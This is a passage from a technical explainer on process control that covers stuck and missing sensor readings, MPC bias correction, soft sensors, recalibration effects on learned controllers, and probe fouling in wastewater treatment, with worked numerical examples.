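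Only a test of the values themselves can catch a stuck instrument, and quiet signals make false alarms more likely. The simplest flatline check, or minimum-variance test, counts consecutive identical readings. Suppose the thermometer reports every ten seconds and, because of rounding, repeats its previous value half the time at random. An alarm after ten repeats would go off falsely about four times a day. Waiting for 20 repeats, or just over three minutes, would reduce this to about once in eight months. If a quieter thermometer repeated its value 90% of the time, the 20-repeat alarm would go off falsely about 100 times a day. Reducing that to once in eight months would require waiting for 117 repeats, or nearly 20 minutes.

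At Buncefield, the gauge was stuck for two and a half hours before the tank overflowed, so detecting the fault within twenty minutes would have been soon enough. But the level in a storage tank should stay constant when the tank is neither filling nor emptying, so the test must run only when the level should be changing. The test also cannot detect an attacker replaying a recording of normal readings, because the recording contains normal noise.

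The COMAH Competent Authority reports that later versions of the Buncefield gauging system could raise an alarm when the level and the filling data disagreed. Such a check needs a reliable flow measurement, and the supervisors had no direct flow reading for the pipeline filling Tank 912. The check would also have to include outflow, because tanks at the depot sometimes supplied road tankers while filling from a pipeline. If the two flows were equal, the level would stay constant even with a working gauge, and a check based only on inflow could raise a false alarm.

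## What happens when an analyzer drops out and another value takes its place?

Product purity is often the quantity that matters most to a plant and the hardest to measure. *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry* (2021) notes that purity and similar controlled variables are often too expensive, or impossible, to measure as frequently as feedback control requires. Even with an analyzer, a plant may get a new value only every 15 or 30 minutes, and none while the instrument is out of service. During an outage, the control software often uses a value from another source.

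### Samples, breakdowns and cycles

Unlike a thermometer, which sits in the process, many analyzers need a sample brought to them. A probe draws the sample from the pipe, a thin line carries it to a shelter, and filters and heaters prepare it for the instrument. Yokogawa, which supplies such instruments, says most online analyzers are laboratory technology repackaged to run unattended and need a high level of care to stay accurate. A blocked filter or a cold sample line can stop the measurement even if the instrument is working.

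Michael Chaney, who supports the analyzers at olefin and polymer plants, told McMillan and Weiner in *Gas Chromatographs Rule* that small amounts of solids, or of liquid mixed with gas, are disastrous to the analysis and can damage the detector. *Control of Kaibel Distillation Column by Estimated Compositions From Temperature Measurements* also describes direct composition measurements as expensive, slow and not very reliable, and temperature measurements as robust, fast and cheap.

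O'Reilly's *General Failure Rates*, a handbook table, lists 100 to 500 failures per million hours for carbon dioxide analyzers, or about one to four a year per analyzer, and 500 to 2,000 for conductivity analyzers, or about 4 to 18 a year. Control Global's *PAT System Reliability* gives average maintenance times of 145 hours a year for a gas chromatograph, 76 for an infrared analyzer and 29 for a pH analyzer. Chaney nevertheless calls gas chromatographs consistently reliable, with a life of about 25 years if technicians keep replacing parts. A chromatograph has to stop for some maintenance, so a controller that depends on one must be able to run without it.

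A gas chromatograph sends a small sample through a long tube, from which the components emerge at different times. ABB, another supplier, says that a timer switches valves and tubes in a fixed cycle to separate them, which makes the technique unsuitable where a plant needs continuous or very fast results. McMillan says in the interview that the delay of such an analyzer is 1.5 times its cycle, plus the time the sample takes to arrive. The analysis takes one cycle, and the result is then on average half a cycle old while it is in use. With a 15-minute cycle, the delay is 22.5 minutes before counting the sample line.

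Sharing an analyzer lengthens the wait for a new value. Chaney describes one chromatograph that serves up to five furnaces in turn, so with five furnaces at 15 minutes each, a furnace would get a new value every 75 minutes. The delay can also depend on the value being measured. His plants measure the viscosity of molten polymer with a pump whose speed varies with the viscosity, and the delay ranges from 9 to 55 minutes.

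### The correction that MPC adds to its predictions

An MPC program can work with such slow measurements because it has a model to rely on between them. Let ŷ be the model's prediction of the present value and y the reading. The program calculates the difference

d = y − ŷ

and adds it to every future prediction, so the prediction for k steps ahead becomes ŷ(t + k) + d. Liu and Sharma, in *Model-Predictive Control of Polyolefin Processes*, define the error with the opposite sign, as predicted minus actual, but the shift is the same. In their example of a fired heater, the program repeats the correction every minute.

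If the program runs every minute and the analyzer reports every 15 minutes, 14 of every 15 runs have no new reading. The simplest solution is to keep the last d, and a program that keeps running during an outage can do the same for longer. It still accounts for its own moves and for any disturbance it measures, such as a change in feed flow, but it has no information about anything missing from the model.

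Suppose an MPC program controls the impurity in a distillation column's product. The model predicts 1.9% and the analyzer reads 2.0%, so d is 0.1%. The limit is also 2.0%, which leaves the impurity no margin. Liu and Sharma explain that the economic part of these programs typically pushes a plant to or near its limits, where it usually earns the most.

### Eight hours on the model alone

The analyzer now fails for eight hours, or 32 cycles. During that time, a slow, unmeasured change in the feed's composition raises the true impurity by 0.05% an hour. The program holds d at 0.1%, so its corrected prediction stays at 2.0% and it leaves the valves where they are. By the end of the outage, the true impurity is 2.4%.

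The program's own moves can add to the error. If an operator relaxes the limit during the outage, for example, the program might try to raise the impurity by 0.5%. If the real column responds 20% more strongly than the model, the true rise is 0.6%. With a working analyzer, the program would have corrected the difference over the next few readings.

When the analyzer comes back, it reads 2.4% against a prediction of 1.9%. The value of d jumps by 0.4% in one cycle, from 0.1% to 0.5%, although the impurity took eight hours to change by that amount. Suppose each percentage point of extra reflux (condensed product returned to the column to purify the rest) lowers the impurity by 0.05%. Correcting the 0.4% would then take 8 more points of reflux, and the program might command most of that increase at once.

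To avoid such steps, many programs filter the correction. With a filter of 0.2, each cycle moves d by only a fifth of the way toward its new value:

new d = old d + 0.2 · (y − ŷ − old d)

The first cycle therefore lets through a fifth of the 0.4%, or 0.08%, and the program outputs 1.6 points of reflux instead of 8. The table assumes the feed composition stops changing when the analyzer returns.

| Analyzer value after the outage | Minutes since the first value | d without a filter | d with a filter of 0.2 |
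|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 0.50% | 0.18% |
| 2nd | 15 | 0.50% | 0.24% |
| 4th | 45 | 0.50% | 0.34% |
| 11th | 150 | 0.50% | 0.47% |

The filter takes two and a half hours to let through 91% of the step, and the column makes off-specification product in the meantime. Ignoring the column's delays, the filter adds about a quarter to the excess impurity that built up during the outage. But it protects against a wrong first value, which is a real risk when a technician has just restarted the instrument. If the first value were 1% too high because of leftover calibration gas, the unfiltered program would request 20 points of unnecessary reflux, while the filtered one would request 4.

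Some predictive controllers instead drop the variable or switch off after a long failure, as the commercial products surveyed by Qin and Badgwell did. Holding d is often better for a short outage, but in the example the error grows with time, and the program does not measure it.

### Five substitutes for a measurement

In the example so far, the program's input showed that the reading was missing. Different problems arise when other software fills the gap with a number and passes it on as an ordinary measurement. The true impurity at the end of the outage is 2.4% in each row below.

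| Substitute | Value after eight hours | How it misleads a controller that takes it for a measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Last value | 2.0% | It does not respond to the controller's moves |
| Long-run average, here 1.8% | 1.8% | It causes a false step at the start and then does not respond to moves |
| Laboratory result | 2.3%, from a sample taken two hours earlier | It describes the column before the latest moves |
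| Soft sensor | 2.4% if its inputs reflect the feed change, otherwise near 2.0% | It moves plausibly even when it is wrong |
| Model prediction, with d held | 2.0% | It always agrees with the model |

Repeating the last value has a different effect from holding d as soon as the program moves a valve. Suppose that an operator switches to a product grade that allows 2.3% impurity. With d held at 0.1%, the program cuts the reflux until the model predicts 2.2%, which gives a corrected prediction of 2.3%, and then stops. If the last value is repeated instead, the reading stays at 2.0% while the model's prediction rises to 2.2%. The program then calculates d = −0.2%, which gives a corrected prediction of 2.0%, and makes the same cut again. If each cut takes full effect within a cycle, four cycles raise the impurity by 1.2 percentage points instead of 0.3.

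Substituting the average causes a false adjustment even when the grade does not change. At the start of the outage, the reading drops from 2.0% to 1.8%, so the column appears to have 0.2% to spare. The program cuts the reflux to use the margin, the reading does not move, and the program cuts again. After four cuts, the true impurity is about 2.8% and the reading is still 1.8%. A learned policy without memory would make the false adjustment only once. But the average is about as typical as an input can be, so an out-of-distribution detector, which tests whether an input differs from the training data, would probably not react to it.

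A laboratory result is a real measurement, but of an earlier state. Suppose a technician takes a sample at hour 6, when the impurity is 2.3% and the model predicts 1.9%. At hour 7, the operator asks the program to lower the impurity by 0.3%, so the prediction falls to 1.6%. The laboratory result arrives at hour 8. Comparing it with the current prediction gives d = 0.7%, but the correct figure for hour 6 was 0.4%, so the program corrects by 0.3% too much. The program can avoid this by storing its predictions and comparing the result with the one from the time of sampling, but an operator who types in the result may not enter that time. The laboratory and the analyzer may also differ by a constant amount, in which case the reading jumps when the program switches from one to the other.

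Feeding the model's prediction back as a measurement does the least damage to the valves, because it amounts to holding d constant, but it disables the check on the model. Liu and Sharma describe how engineers compare the average prediction error with the measurement noise. An error well outside the noise suggests that the model no longer matches the plant. When the prediction replaces the measurement, the difference between the two stops varying, so a monitoring report could count the eight hours in which the model went wrong by 0.4% among the model's best.

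### Soft sensors in the loop

A soft sensor is usually the most informative substitute because it uses live measurements. Lawrence and colleagues distinguish soft sensors built from physical laws, soft sensors fitted only to plant data, and hybrids, which use data to set the parameters of a physical model. *The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice* (2022) describes soft sensors as heavily deployed in chemical and petrochemical plants. Engineers are supposed to test a new soft sensor on several sets of fresh data before using it, and to recalibrate or rebuild it when its performance deteriorates. Deterioration is hard to notice during an analyzer outage because there is little to compare the estimates with.

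The estimates can go wrong quickly when a plant changes its operating conditions. Smets, Boon and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring Distillation Product Composition*, compared data-driven and hybrid soft sensors on two industrial plants. At a styrene plant, they trained the models on one month of data and tested them on six weeks from the following year. By then, the plant had lowered the pressure at the top of a column from 160 to 137 millibars, and the temperature there had fallen from 71 to 66 °C. The data-driven models had matched the analyzer well in training but failed completely in the test. The model trained on a single day was so far off that its prediction did not fit on the graph.

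A mixture's boiling temperature depends on both its composition and the pressure. The hybrid model includes pressure in its equations, and it continued to estimate the main component well. It performed poorly on trace components, such as toluene at about 0.09%, where the data-driven models did better in training. Smets and colleagues compared the estimates with analyzer values but did not use the estimates for control. In a control loop, a model that attributed the 5 °C drop to composition would have made the controller correct for a product change that had not occurred.

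Control also adds a problem that such comparisons cannot reveal. A soft sensor often computes its estimate from variables that the controller itself moves. Suppose that the impurity in the earlier example follows

x = 2.0 − 0.05(u − 50) + w

where u is the reflux in percent and w is the effect of the feed composition. If the feed was steady when engineers collected the data, a soft sensor fitted to them might be

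estimate = 2.0 − 0.05(u − 50)

When the feed changes and w rises to 0.4%, the true impurity becomes 2.4% and the estimate stays at 2.0%. If an operator then asks for 1.8%, the controller raises the reflux to 54%, the estimate falls to exactly 1.8%, and the true impurity settles at 2.2%. The estimate is calculated only from the controller's own output, so the loop appears to work perfectly even though the controller no longer gets any feedback from the product.

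Real soft sensors usually include temperatures and flows, which respond to some disturbances, so most of them lose only part of the feedback. They can also make it worse. As with the heated tank, feedback can reverse a correlation in the archive, here so that high reflux goes with high impurity. A careless fit might then give the wrong sign:

estimate = 2.0 + 0.02(u − 50)

Suppose the estimate is 0.1% above the target. The controller still expects 2 points of extra reflux to remove the error, but the extra reflux raises the estimate by another 0.04%. The next move is 2.8 points, and each later move is 1.4 times the one before. On the eighth move the reflux reaches 100%. The product is then far purer than necessary and the column wastes energy, while the estimated impurity is higher than at the start.

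An engineer could miss this fault when testing on archived data, because the wrong sign fits that data. *Control of Kaibel Distillation Column by Estimated Compositions From Temperature Measurements* therefore derives separate estimators for open-loop and closed-loop use. In *Control of an Industrial Distillation Column Using a Hybrid Model*, Elsheikh, Ortmanns and colleagues combine a neural-network soft sensor with a process model whose range of validity they adapt. Limiting the range should help when a controller moves a column toward conditions the data did not cover, but it cannot restore information missing from the inputs.

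### When the archive keeps the substitute

Plants often store substituted values under the same tag as the analyzer's readings. If the archive does not mark them, they become training data. In conventional MPC, engineers handle such gaps with what Liu and Sharma call data slicing. They cut out the periods in which an instrument failed or data were missing, which requires knowing when those periods were, and fit the model to the remaining slices. The fit uses the change from one value to the next, so each slice can start from a different level.

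If some analyzer failures remain in the training data, the model underestimates the effect of the valves. Suppose the analyzer's last value is repeated in 10% of the records, spread evenly over large and small valve moves. In those records the valve moves but the recorded composition stays the same, so an ordinary least-squares fit gives about 90% of the true effect. An optimizer using that model would move the valve about 11% too far at every correction.

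Even correct analyzer data contain many filled-in values when other instruments report more often. In one case that Smets and colleagues studied, the plant data came every minute and the chromatograph values every 30 minutes. The team aligned them with spline interpolation, which draws a smooth curve through the measured points, so 29 of every 30 composition values were calculated. The curve between two analyses depends on both, so the value for minute 10 contains information that the analyzer did not produce until minute 30. This is reasonable for fitting a soft sensor, but using such values as training inputs for a policy would give it information about the future that is unavailable in operation.

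Filling gaps in the analyzer's record with a soft sensor's own estimates does subtler damage. If engineers later rebuild the soft sensor from that record, the new version learns partly from the old one's errors. The test error would go down, because the new version is most accurate on the values the old one filled in.

A controller that keeps learning on the plant could also collect misleading rewards. While the composition reading is frozen at 2.0%, the quality part of the reward stays constant whatever the controller does, but the energy part still improves when it cuts the reflux. Over 32 cycles, it would receive consistent evidence that purification uses energy and has no benefit.

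### A wastewater simulator with hidden readings

Gaps can be marked instead of filled. Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic (2026), in *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment*, built a learned simulator that accepts data with marked gaps. It uses two years of data from the Avedøre treatment plant near Copenhagen, where 43% of the values are missing and the time between samples varies from 1 to 20 minutes. The simulator takes recent readings and a planned sequence of control actions and predicts ammonium, nitrate, nitrous oxide, oxygen and suspended solids over about 33 hours.

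For each variable, the model receives the value, the last known value, a mask showing whether a sensor measured the value, the time since the last measurement, and the rate of change. Simethy and colleagues chose not to fill gaps by repeating old values, which they say would introduce systematic false confidence.

To test outages, they hid some of the most recent readings in 64 periods from the test data and measured how much the prediction error rose. The model looks back over 512 time steps, so the longest outage removed about 70% of its recent history for four variables. The table gives the increases they report.

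| Readings hidden | Ammonium error | Nitrate error | Nitrous oxide error | Oxygen error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonium, last 60 steps | +2.2% | +1.6% | Near zero | Near zero |
| Ammonium and oxygen, last 180 steps | +5.1% | Not given | +1.7% | Not given |
| Ammonium, nitrate, nitrous oxide and oxygen, last 360 steps | +6.3% | +9.6% | +3.6% | +2.8% |

These increases are small. The typical ammonium error in the main test was 0.82 mg/L, so a 6.3% rise would be about 0.05 mg/L. The paper's figures imply anywhere from one to two minutes per step, so the longest outage lasted between 6 and 12 hours, a range that includes the eight-hour example above.

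Several features of the test make the results look better than a plant could expect. The simulator received the actual future control actions and influent flow, whereas an operator would have only planned actions and a flow forecast. The test used only the 4.4% of candidate periods in which every later reading was available, so it excluded times when the sensors kept failing. The reported error also appears to be an average over the whole 33 hours, so the increase may have been larger in the first few hours, when recent readings matter most.

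The test measures prediction and involves no controller. Simethy and colleagues present the simulator as a tool for comparing plans, with an operator reviewing the results before changing anything. Another of their experiments shows why a good forecast would not be enough for control. In two selected periods, lowering the oxygen set point by 0.2 mg/L reduced the predicted ammonium at the end of the forecast by 1.9 and 2.3 mg/L, and raising it by the same amount increased the ammonium. Engineers would usually expect the opposite, because bacteria need oxygen to convert ammonium. The researchers warn that the responses are associations learned from plant records and may not show the effects of aeration. An optimizer that treated them as causal would reduce aeration, and the resulting error could be many times larger than the 0.05 mg/L from the longest outage.

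The mask also prevents the error that a substituted value causes, because the model always receives a signal that the reading is missing. Simethy and colleagues do not report the same test with old values labeled as measured. That comparison would show how much the mask helped keep the increase in error small, and how much was due to a biological process changing slowly enough for a model to do without recent readings.

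## Why can a correct recalibration upset a learned controller?

Recalibrating an instrument makes its readings more accurate, but a controller that learned from the inaccurate readings may then control worse. Training tied each action to a reading that contained the error, so after the correction the same plant state produces a reading that used to correspond to a different state. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) describe this problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, based on their experience with software at Google. They write that a model that uses a miscalibrated signal has probably been fitted to the error, so silently correcting the signal will suddenly affect the model. They offer this as an example and give no measurements.

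Suppose the heated tank's thermometer read 3 °C low for the whole period in which engineers collected training data. The operators relied on laboratory tests of the product, so they kept the tank at a true 80 °C while the thermometer showed 77 °C. A policy trained on these records might learn

u = 50 + 2(77 − y)

This policy works well as long as the thermometer keeps reading 3 °C low. When a technician corrects the thermometer, the reading jumps from 77 to 80 °C and the policy immediately reduces the valve opening from 50% to 44%, although nothing in the tank has changed. As the tank cools, the policy partly reopens the valve, and the tank settles at 77.9 °C with the valve at 48.2%, just as it would if an accurate thermometer had started to read 3 °C high. This leaves the tank 2.1 °C too cold.

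Whether a recalibration does harm depends on where the training target came from. If the reward had used the thermometer's reading and a target of 80 °C, the policy would have learned u = 52.5 + 2(80 − y) and held the tank at a true 83 °C. Correcting the thermometer would then bring the tank down to 80.9 °C, closer to the target. Engineers who do not know whether the target came from the laboratory or the thermometer cannot predict whether a recalibration will help or harm.

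A PI loop in the first situation would have had a set point of 77 °C, because that reading went with good product. If the set point stayed the same after the recalibration, the loop would do worse than the policy and cool the tank to a true 77 °C. But an operator can fix this by changing one number, the set point, to 80 °C, and if the change coincides with the recalibration, the valve does not move. A neural network has no single number to change, because the old scale is spread over its weights. If the policy takes the set point as an input, raising it by 3 °C may help, but only as far as the network uses the difference between set point and reading. The network may also use the reading for other purposes, such as estimating heat losses.

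A trained model inside an optimizer is easier to repair if the program shifts the model's predictions to match the latest reading, as MPC usually does. After the recalibration, the shift changes by 3 °C at the next reading, and the operator only has to adjust the target. This works for a constant error. But if the old thermometer had read 95% of the true value, the model would also have learned that each percent of valve opening adds 1.14 °C instead of 1.2 °C, and shifting the predictions does not correct that slope.

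### Other changes that shift a reading

Maintenance and software work can change a sensor's reading in many ways while the plant stays the same. The table shows how some of these changes affect the policy u = 50 + 2(80 − y), which was trained with an accurate thermometer, and a PI loop with a set point of 80.

| Change | Reading at a true 80 °C | Policy's first valve position | Tank settles with the policy | Tank settles with the PI loop |
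|---|---|---|---|---|
| A technician moves the probe to a spot that is 2 °C cooler | 78 | 54% | 81.4 °C | 82 °C |
| A new transmitter covers 0 to 200 °C, but the control system still assumes 0 to 160 °C | 64 | 82% | 93.2 °C | 100 °C |
| The reading switches to °F | 176 | 0% | 36.7 °C | 26.7 °C |
| The tag now points to the feed water thermometer | 20 | 100% | Water boils | Water boils |
| Engineers recalculate the policy's input scaling | 80 | 42% | 78.3 °C | 80 °C |

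Except for the scaling error, the PI loop performs as badly as the policy or worse. The policy's disadvantage is that it may read dozens of tags, and few people in the plant know which ones. A range check would reject the reading of 176, but 78, 64 and 20 are all plausible temperatures.

The problem in the last row can occur without any change to an instrument. Before a reading reaches a neural network, software usually subtracts the average of the training data and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose these were 80 and 2 °C, and someone recalculates them from a quieter month as 78 and 1 °C. At a true 80 °C, the network then receives the input it used to receive at 84 °C. The new constants also double the policy's gain, so each degree now moves the valve by 4 points instead of 2.

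The policy cannot detect any of these errors from the tag alone, because it receives the number 64 without a unit, range or instrument name. Sculley and colleagues list such bare numbers among the warning signs of a badly designed machine learning system.

A replacement thermometer that responds more slowly would not appear in the table, because it reads the same as the old one in a steady tank. After a disturbance, it has much the same effect as a delayed reading.

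### Published cases

Published measurements of a recalibration upsetting a learned process controller are hard to find. The evidence from industrial equipment concerns models that monitor the equipment without controlling it. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes an attack detector that was trained on 2015 data and performed much worse on data from later years. The paper lists recalibrated equipment, wear, aging sensors and a changing environment as possible causes, but their effects can't be separated in the data.

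*Condition Monitoring with Machine Learning* (2025) used records from Vestas wind turbines to measure slow losses of performance. The blade load signals changed substantially in the years before 2018, probably because of sensor recalibrations. One turbine seemed to need less wind than before for a similar output, which the paper attributes to a recalibration. A controller that relied on such a signal could have adjusted to an improvement that never took place.

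Tests with learned controllers come from robots. In *DexSkin*, Wistreich, Shi and colleagues (2025) covered a gripper's fingers with a soft skin containing 120 pressure-sensing points and trained a policy to turn a pen in its grip. In the harder test, a person turned the pen back and the robot had to detect this and repeat the movement. It succeeded in 20 of 20 trials with the original skins. When the team swapped the left and right skins, much as a plant might mix up two tags of the same type, it succeeded in 12. With replacement skins from another batch, it succeeded in 5.

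Replacing a sensor affects a learned controller less when the replacement is more like the original. *AnySkin* (Bhirangi, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2024) compared two types of magnetic tactile skin on a task in which a robot inserts a plug. Replacing a skin with another of the same type cut the policy's performance by 43% for the older type and 13% for the newer, more uniform type. With the older type, shifting a skin by one millimeter changed the signal more than replacing it did.

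Akhare, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls*, trained policies in simulation to calm a chaotic flow with eight sensors and four actuators. Performance dropped significantly when they moved the sensors at random, typically by about 2% of the length of the flow. One network took the sensor positions as an input, but it kept its performance only when the positions had varied during training.

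### The sawtooth

When an instrument repeatedly drifts and is corrected, its error follows a sawtooth pattern. If a technician corrects the tank's drifting thermometer every 60 days, the error climbs from 0 to 3 °C between corrections, then drops back to 0 in a single step.

If engineers train a policy across several such cycles and judge it by laboratory results, a true 80 °C appears in the data as every reading from 80 to 83 °C. Without any sign of the date, the policy can do no better than aim for the middle:

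u = 50 + 2(81.5 − y)

The tank then runs at 81.1 °C just after each recalibration and at 78.9 °C just before the next one. A policy trained only on accurate readings would let the temperature fall from 80 °C to 77.9 °C over the same period. Training on the sawtooth roughly halves the largest error, but it also creates an error just after recalibration, when the thermometer is most accurate and engineers are most likely to believe that everything is in order.

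Engineers would miss this if they picked test days at random, because most of those days would have neighbors from the same cycle in the training data. In *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift*, Schaller, Kruse and colleagues (2025) found that such random splits overstate how well models cope with drift. They instead trained on early batches and tested on later ones, using 13,910 recordings that an array of 16 gas sensors made over 36 months. They consider this dataset the only one that fully represents sensor drift in practice. The models had to identify the gas in a test chamber, so the results concern recognition, not control.

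Data with recorded recalibrations are even scarcer. *Transformer-Based Predictive Maintenance for Risk-Aware Instrument Calibration* (2026) needed them to predict when an instrument is due for calibration, but the engine records it used contained none, so the researchers inserted up to three artificial resets into each record. They made some of the resets imperfect by splicing in altered data from the early life of another engine.

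Models that update themselves in operation handle a sensor's gradual drift better than the sudden change at recalibration. Lawrence and colleagues report that, for soft sensors, shifting the output toward laboratory values is more popular than retraining the model. Suppose software corrects the tank's thermometer in the same way, closing a fifth of the gap to a portable reference thermometer once a day. During the drift, the corrected reading stays within about 0.25 °C of the true temperature. On the day of the recalibration, the software still subtracts about 2.8 °C from a reading that is now correct, so a policy trained on accurate readings heats the tank to 82 °C. The error takes five daily checks to fall below 1 °C.

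Gains from updating can be modest even without a step. *Staying Alive* (2025) compares ways of maintaining a neural network for a refinery column with a drifting flow sensor. Compared with no maintenance, retraining lowered the network's mean squared error by 15% and online updating by 18%.

Both methods need true values to learn from. *Assessing Machine Learning Approaches to Address IoT Sensor Drift* (2021) points out that these are usually unavailable for cheap networked sensors that have drifted. Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, replace the true values with agreement among several networks. Each network receives a different random selection of the readings. At every step, all the networks train toward their combined action, weighted by each one's confidence.

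Lemmel and colleagues tested the method on a simulated walking robot. A sudden shift of 0.1 in one joint-angle reading stopped the robot from walking. Networks that each received about 50% or 70% of the readings recovered nearly their original performance over 100 episodes of updating. Networks that all received every reading did not recover, presumably because the false value had affected all of them. A plant could not accept a long period of bad control while its controller recovered. The method also depends on most networks being unaffected, and Lemmel and colleagues have not tested it with errors in several sensors at once, which a maintenance shutdown could produce.

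### Repairs and their costs

The quickest repair is to put the old error back. If software subtracts 3 °C before the corrected reading reaches the policy, the policy receives 77 °C at a true 80 °C and leaves the valve at 50%. Wistreich and colleagues did something similar with their robot skins. They applied a known, rising air pressure to each skin, fitted a curve to every sensing point, and used these curves to translate the new readings to the old scale. Success rose from 5 to 14 of 20 trials with the replacement skins and from 12 to 16 with the swapped ones, so the translation recovered most of the loss.

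Software engineers similarly keep a frozen copy of a signal until they have checked the new version. Sculley and colleagues warn that such copies go stale and that someone has to maintain several versions of the same signal. In a plant, one thermometer would have two tags, one of which deliberately keeps the old, incorrect calibration. Another engineer might build a report or a soft sensor on that tag without telling anybody.

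Engineers can also remove the offset gradually, for example by 0.1 °C a day over 30 days. The valve no longer jumps, but the tank cools by about 0.07 °C a day and still ends up at 77.9 °C. The gradual change gives engineers time to install a new policy or change a target. If they do neither, the error only builds up more slowly.

Another approach gives the policy the calibration record as an input. With t as the number of days since the last calibration, the policy for the sawtooth could be

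u = 50 + 2(80 + 0.05t − y)

which holds the tank at 80 °C on every day of the cycle. It relies on the record being right. If a technician logs a visit without adjusting anything, t returns to zero while the thermometer still reads 3 °C high, and the tank falls to 77.9 °C. Recording the size of each adjustment would help. The flow control experiment also suggests that such an input is useless unless it varied during training, and a plant that calibrates a thermometer once a year gets two examples in two years.

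Much of this information exists only as text in maintenance logs. In *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation*, Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026) use a language model to read such logs for soft sensors that engineers may not alter. The model classifies the present error by whether it looks like a fixed offset, a change of scale, a slower response or a change in the process. The system then adds a limited correction to the soft sensor's output. The correction is smaller when the evidence is weak.

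In tests based on a mineral thickener in Nanjing, the faults included a pressure sensor bias, a flow scaling error and a delayed pressure signal. Average error under these faults fell by 20% to 26% for five of seven soft sensors and rose for the other two. For the soft sensor that Zong and colleagues examined in detail, a version without the language model achieved about four-fifths of the improvement using process signals and late measurements of the true value, so the logs added only a little. Trials in longer closed-loop production have not yet been done.

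A trial run with the controller's output disconnected can reveal a shifted input before it affects the valve. On the tank, a PI loop would hold a true 80 °C with the valve at 50%, while the policy would calculate 44% without acting on it, so the gap would be visible immediately. The gap overstates the final error, because the policy would settle at 48.2% if connected. The trial covers only the conditions of those few days, and the plant loses the policy's savings during it. It also requires a working conventional loop, which may be out of tune if the policy has run the valve for years.

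Retraining removes the old scale from the weights if engineers can first correct the error in the archived data. A calibration record usually gives the error on only one day. If a technician finds a 3 °C error after 60 days, engineers might assume it grew steadily. But if the thermometer had jumped by 3 °C on day 30, the corrected history would be off by 1.5 °C just before and just after the jump. The wind turbine researchers avoided this problem by using only years in which the signals were stable. Together with their other filters, this left 35 turbines. Retraining also means testing and approving the controller again, and Zong and colleagues note that changing the parameters of a validated industrial model invalidates its certification.

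### Change procedures

Plants usually review changes to equipment and control logic under a procedure called management of change. Routine calibration is normally exempt because it only restores an instrument to its specification. The exemption is reasonable for a PI loop, whose set point anyone can look up, but adjusting any input to a learned controller has the same effect as changing the controller itself.

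A workable rule would start with a list of every tag the policy reads, including those behind its soft sensors. Each tag would have a limit above which a technician must tell the controller's owner before adjusting the instrument. The policy's slope helps to set this limit. On the heated tank, an adjustment of 1 °C moves the tank by 0.7 °C, so if the product tolerates an error of 1 °C, the limit should be about 1.4 °C. For a larger adjustment, the operator would switch the valve to the PI loop while the technician works, then reconnect the policy after a trial run. After a shutdown, engineers would have to test all the adjusted instruments together, since many small shifts could add up in the policy's output.

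If the rule sets the limit too low, a technician who needs approval for every half-degree correction may put the work off while the thermometer keeps drifting.

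## What do fouled probes do to automated water and wastewater treatment?

Probes in wastewater drift faster than most plant instruments because bacteria grow on them, forming a layer called biofilm between the sensing surface and the water. Plants use the readings to control blowers, pumps and chemical doses, so a dirty probe changes the treatment.

### How a film changes each reading

An electrochemical oxygen probe consumes the oxygen that passes through a thin membrane and measures the resulting current. Biofilm on the membrane slows the flow of oxygen to the probe, and its bacteria use up some of the oxygen, so the probe usually reads low. An optical probe measures how strongly oxygen dims a glowing coating. In *Sensor bias impact on efficient aeration control during diurnal load variations*, Samuelsson, Olsson and colleagues (2021) report that an electrochemical probe read about 1 mg/L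 low after a month without manual cleaning, and that an optical probe read high by a similar amount after 14 days, despite automatic air-jet cleaning.

With a set point of 2 mg/L, a control loop using the electrochemical probe would hold the tank at 3 mg/L, which wastes air. A loop using the optical probe would hold it at 1 mg/L, and the bacteria that treat the water might run short of oxygen.

These figures seem to come from experiments at Stockholm's Bromma plant, which Samuelsson (2021) describes in his doctoral thesis, *Sensor Fault Detection and Process Monitoring in Water Resource Recovery Facilities*. Over seven months, he repeatedly let biofilm grow on one optical and one electrochemical oxygen probe and compared them with reference probes that staff cleaned by hand. The optical probe was off by 0.3 mg/L within a week in summer, while the electrochemical probe took more than 60 days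 to reach the same error in winter. The optical probe's error grew steadily for 10 to 28 days and then accelerated, passing 2 mg/L in four of the six test periods. If the set point is 2 mg/L, a probe that reads more than 2 mg/L too high stays above it even when the tank has no oxygen, so the controller turns the air down as far as it can.

The direction of the drift is less certain than the drift itself. An earlier Swedish study found that an optical probe read low, and Samuelsson tested only one make. In one period the reference probe had also fouled, and the apparent error changed each time somebody cleaned the reference probe.

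When Samuelsson scratched off more than half of the optical probe's coating, its reading fell by another 1 mg/L. Piercing the electrochemical probe's membrane with a needle and then a screwdriver shifted the reading by only about 0.1 mg/L, so a broken probe can still give a nearly normal reading.

Measured drift rates are harder to find for the other probes, but their chemistry shows what kind of error to expect. An ion-selective ammonium probe produces a voltage that rises by about 59 millivolts for each tenfold increase in concentration. If the voltage drifts upward by 10 millivolts, every reading is about 1.5 times too high, so 1 mg/L reads as 1.5 and 20 mg/L reads as 30. A bias in the voltage therefore becomes a gain error in the reading. Samuelsson and colleagues had seen signs that such a probe drifts downward, but knew of no published estimate of its bias.

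A pH probe produces about 59 millivolts per pH unit. This response weakens as the probe's glass ages, so readings move toward pH 7, where the voltage is zero. After a 5% loss, a true pH of 9 reads as 8.9. A clogged reference junction, the small opening that connects the probe's reference electrode to the water, shifts all readings by the same amount.

Chlorine readings can be wrong because of film on the chlorine probe or an error in the pH probe. A film that blocks or consumes chlorine lowers the reading, so the controller adds too much chlorine. Many chlorine probes detect only hypochlorous acid, which makes up about half of the free chlorine at pH 7.5 and less at higher pH, so the instrument uses a pH reading to calculate the total. If the pH probe reads 7.8 at a true 7.5, the calculated chlorine is 1.5 times too high. A controller with a set point of 1 mg/L would then hold the true level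 at 0.67 mg/L, which could leave the water poorly disinfected.

### Ammonium-based aeration control

Bacteria in a plant's aerated tanks turn ammonium into nitrate, a step called nitrification, and they need more oxygen when more ammonium arrives. Ammonium-based aeration control adjusts the air to the load with a cascade of PI loops:

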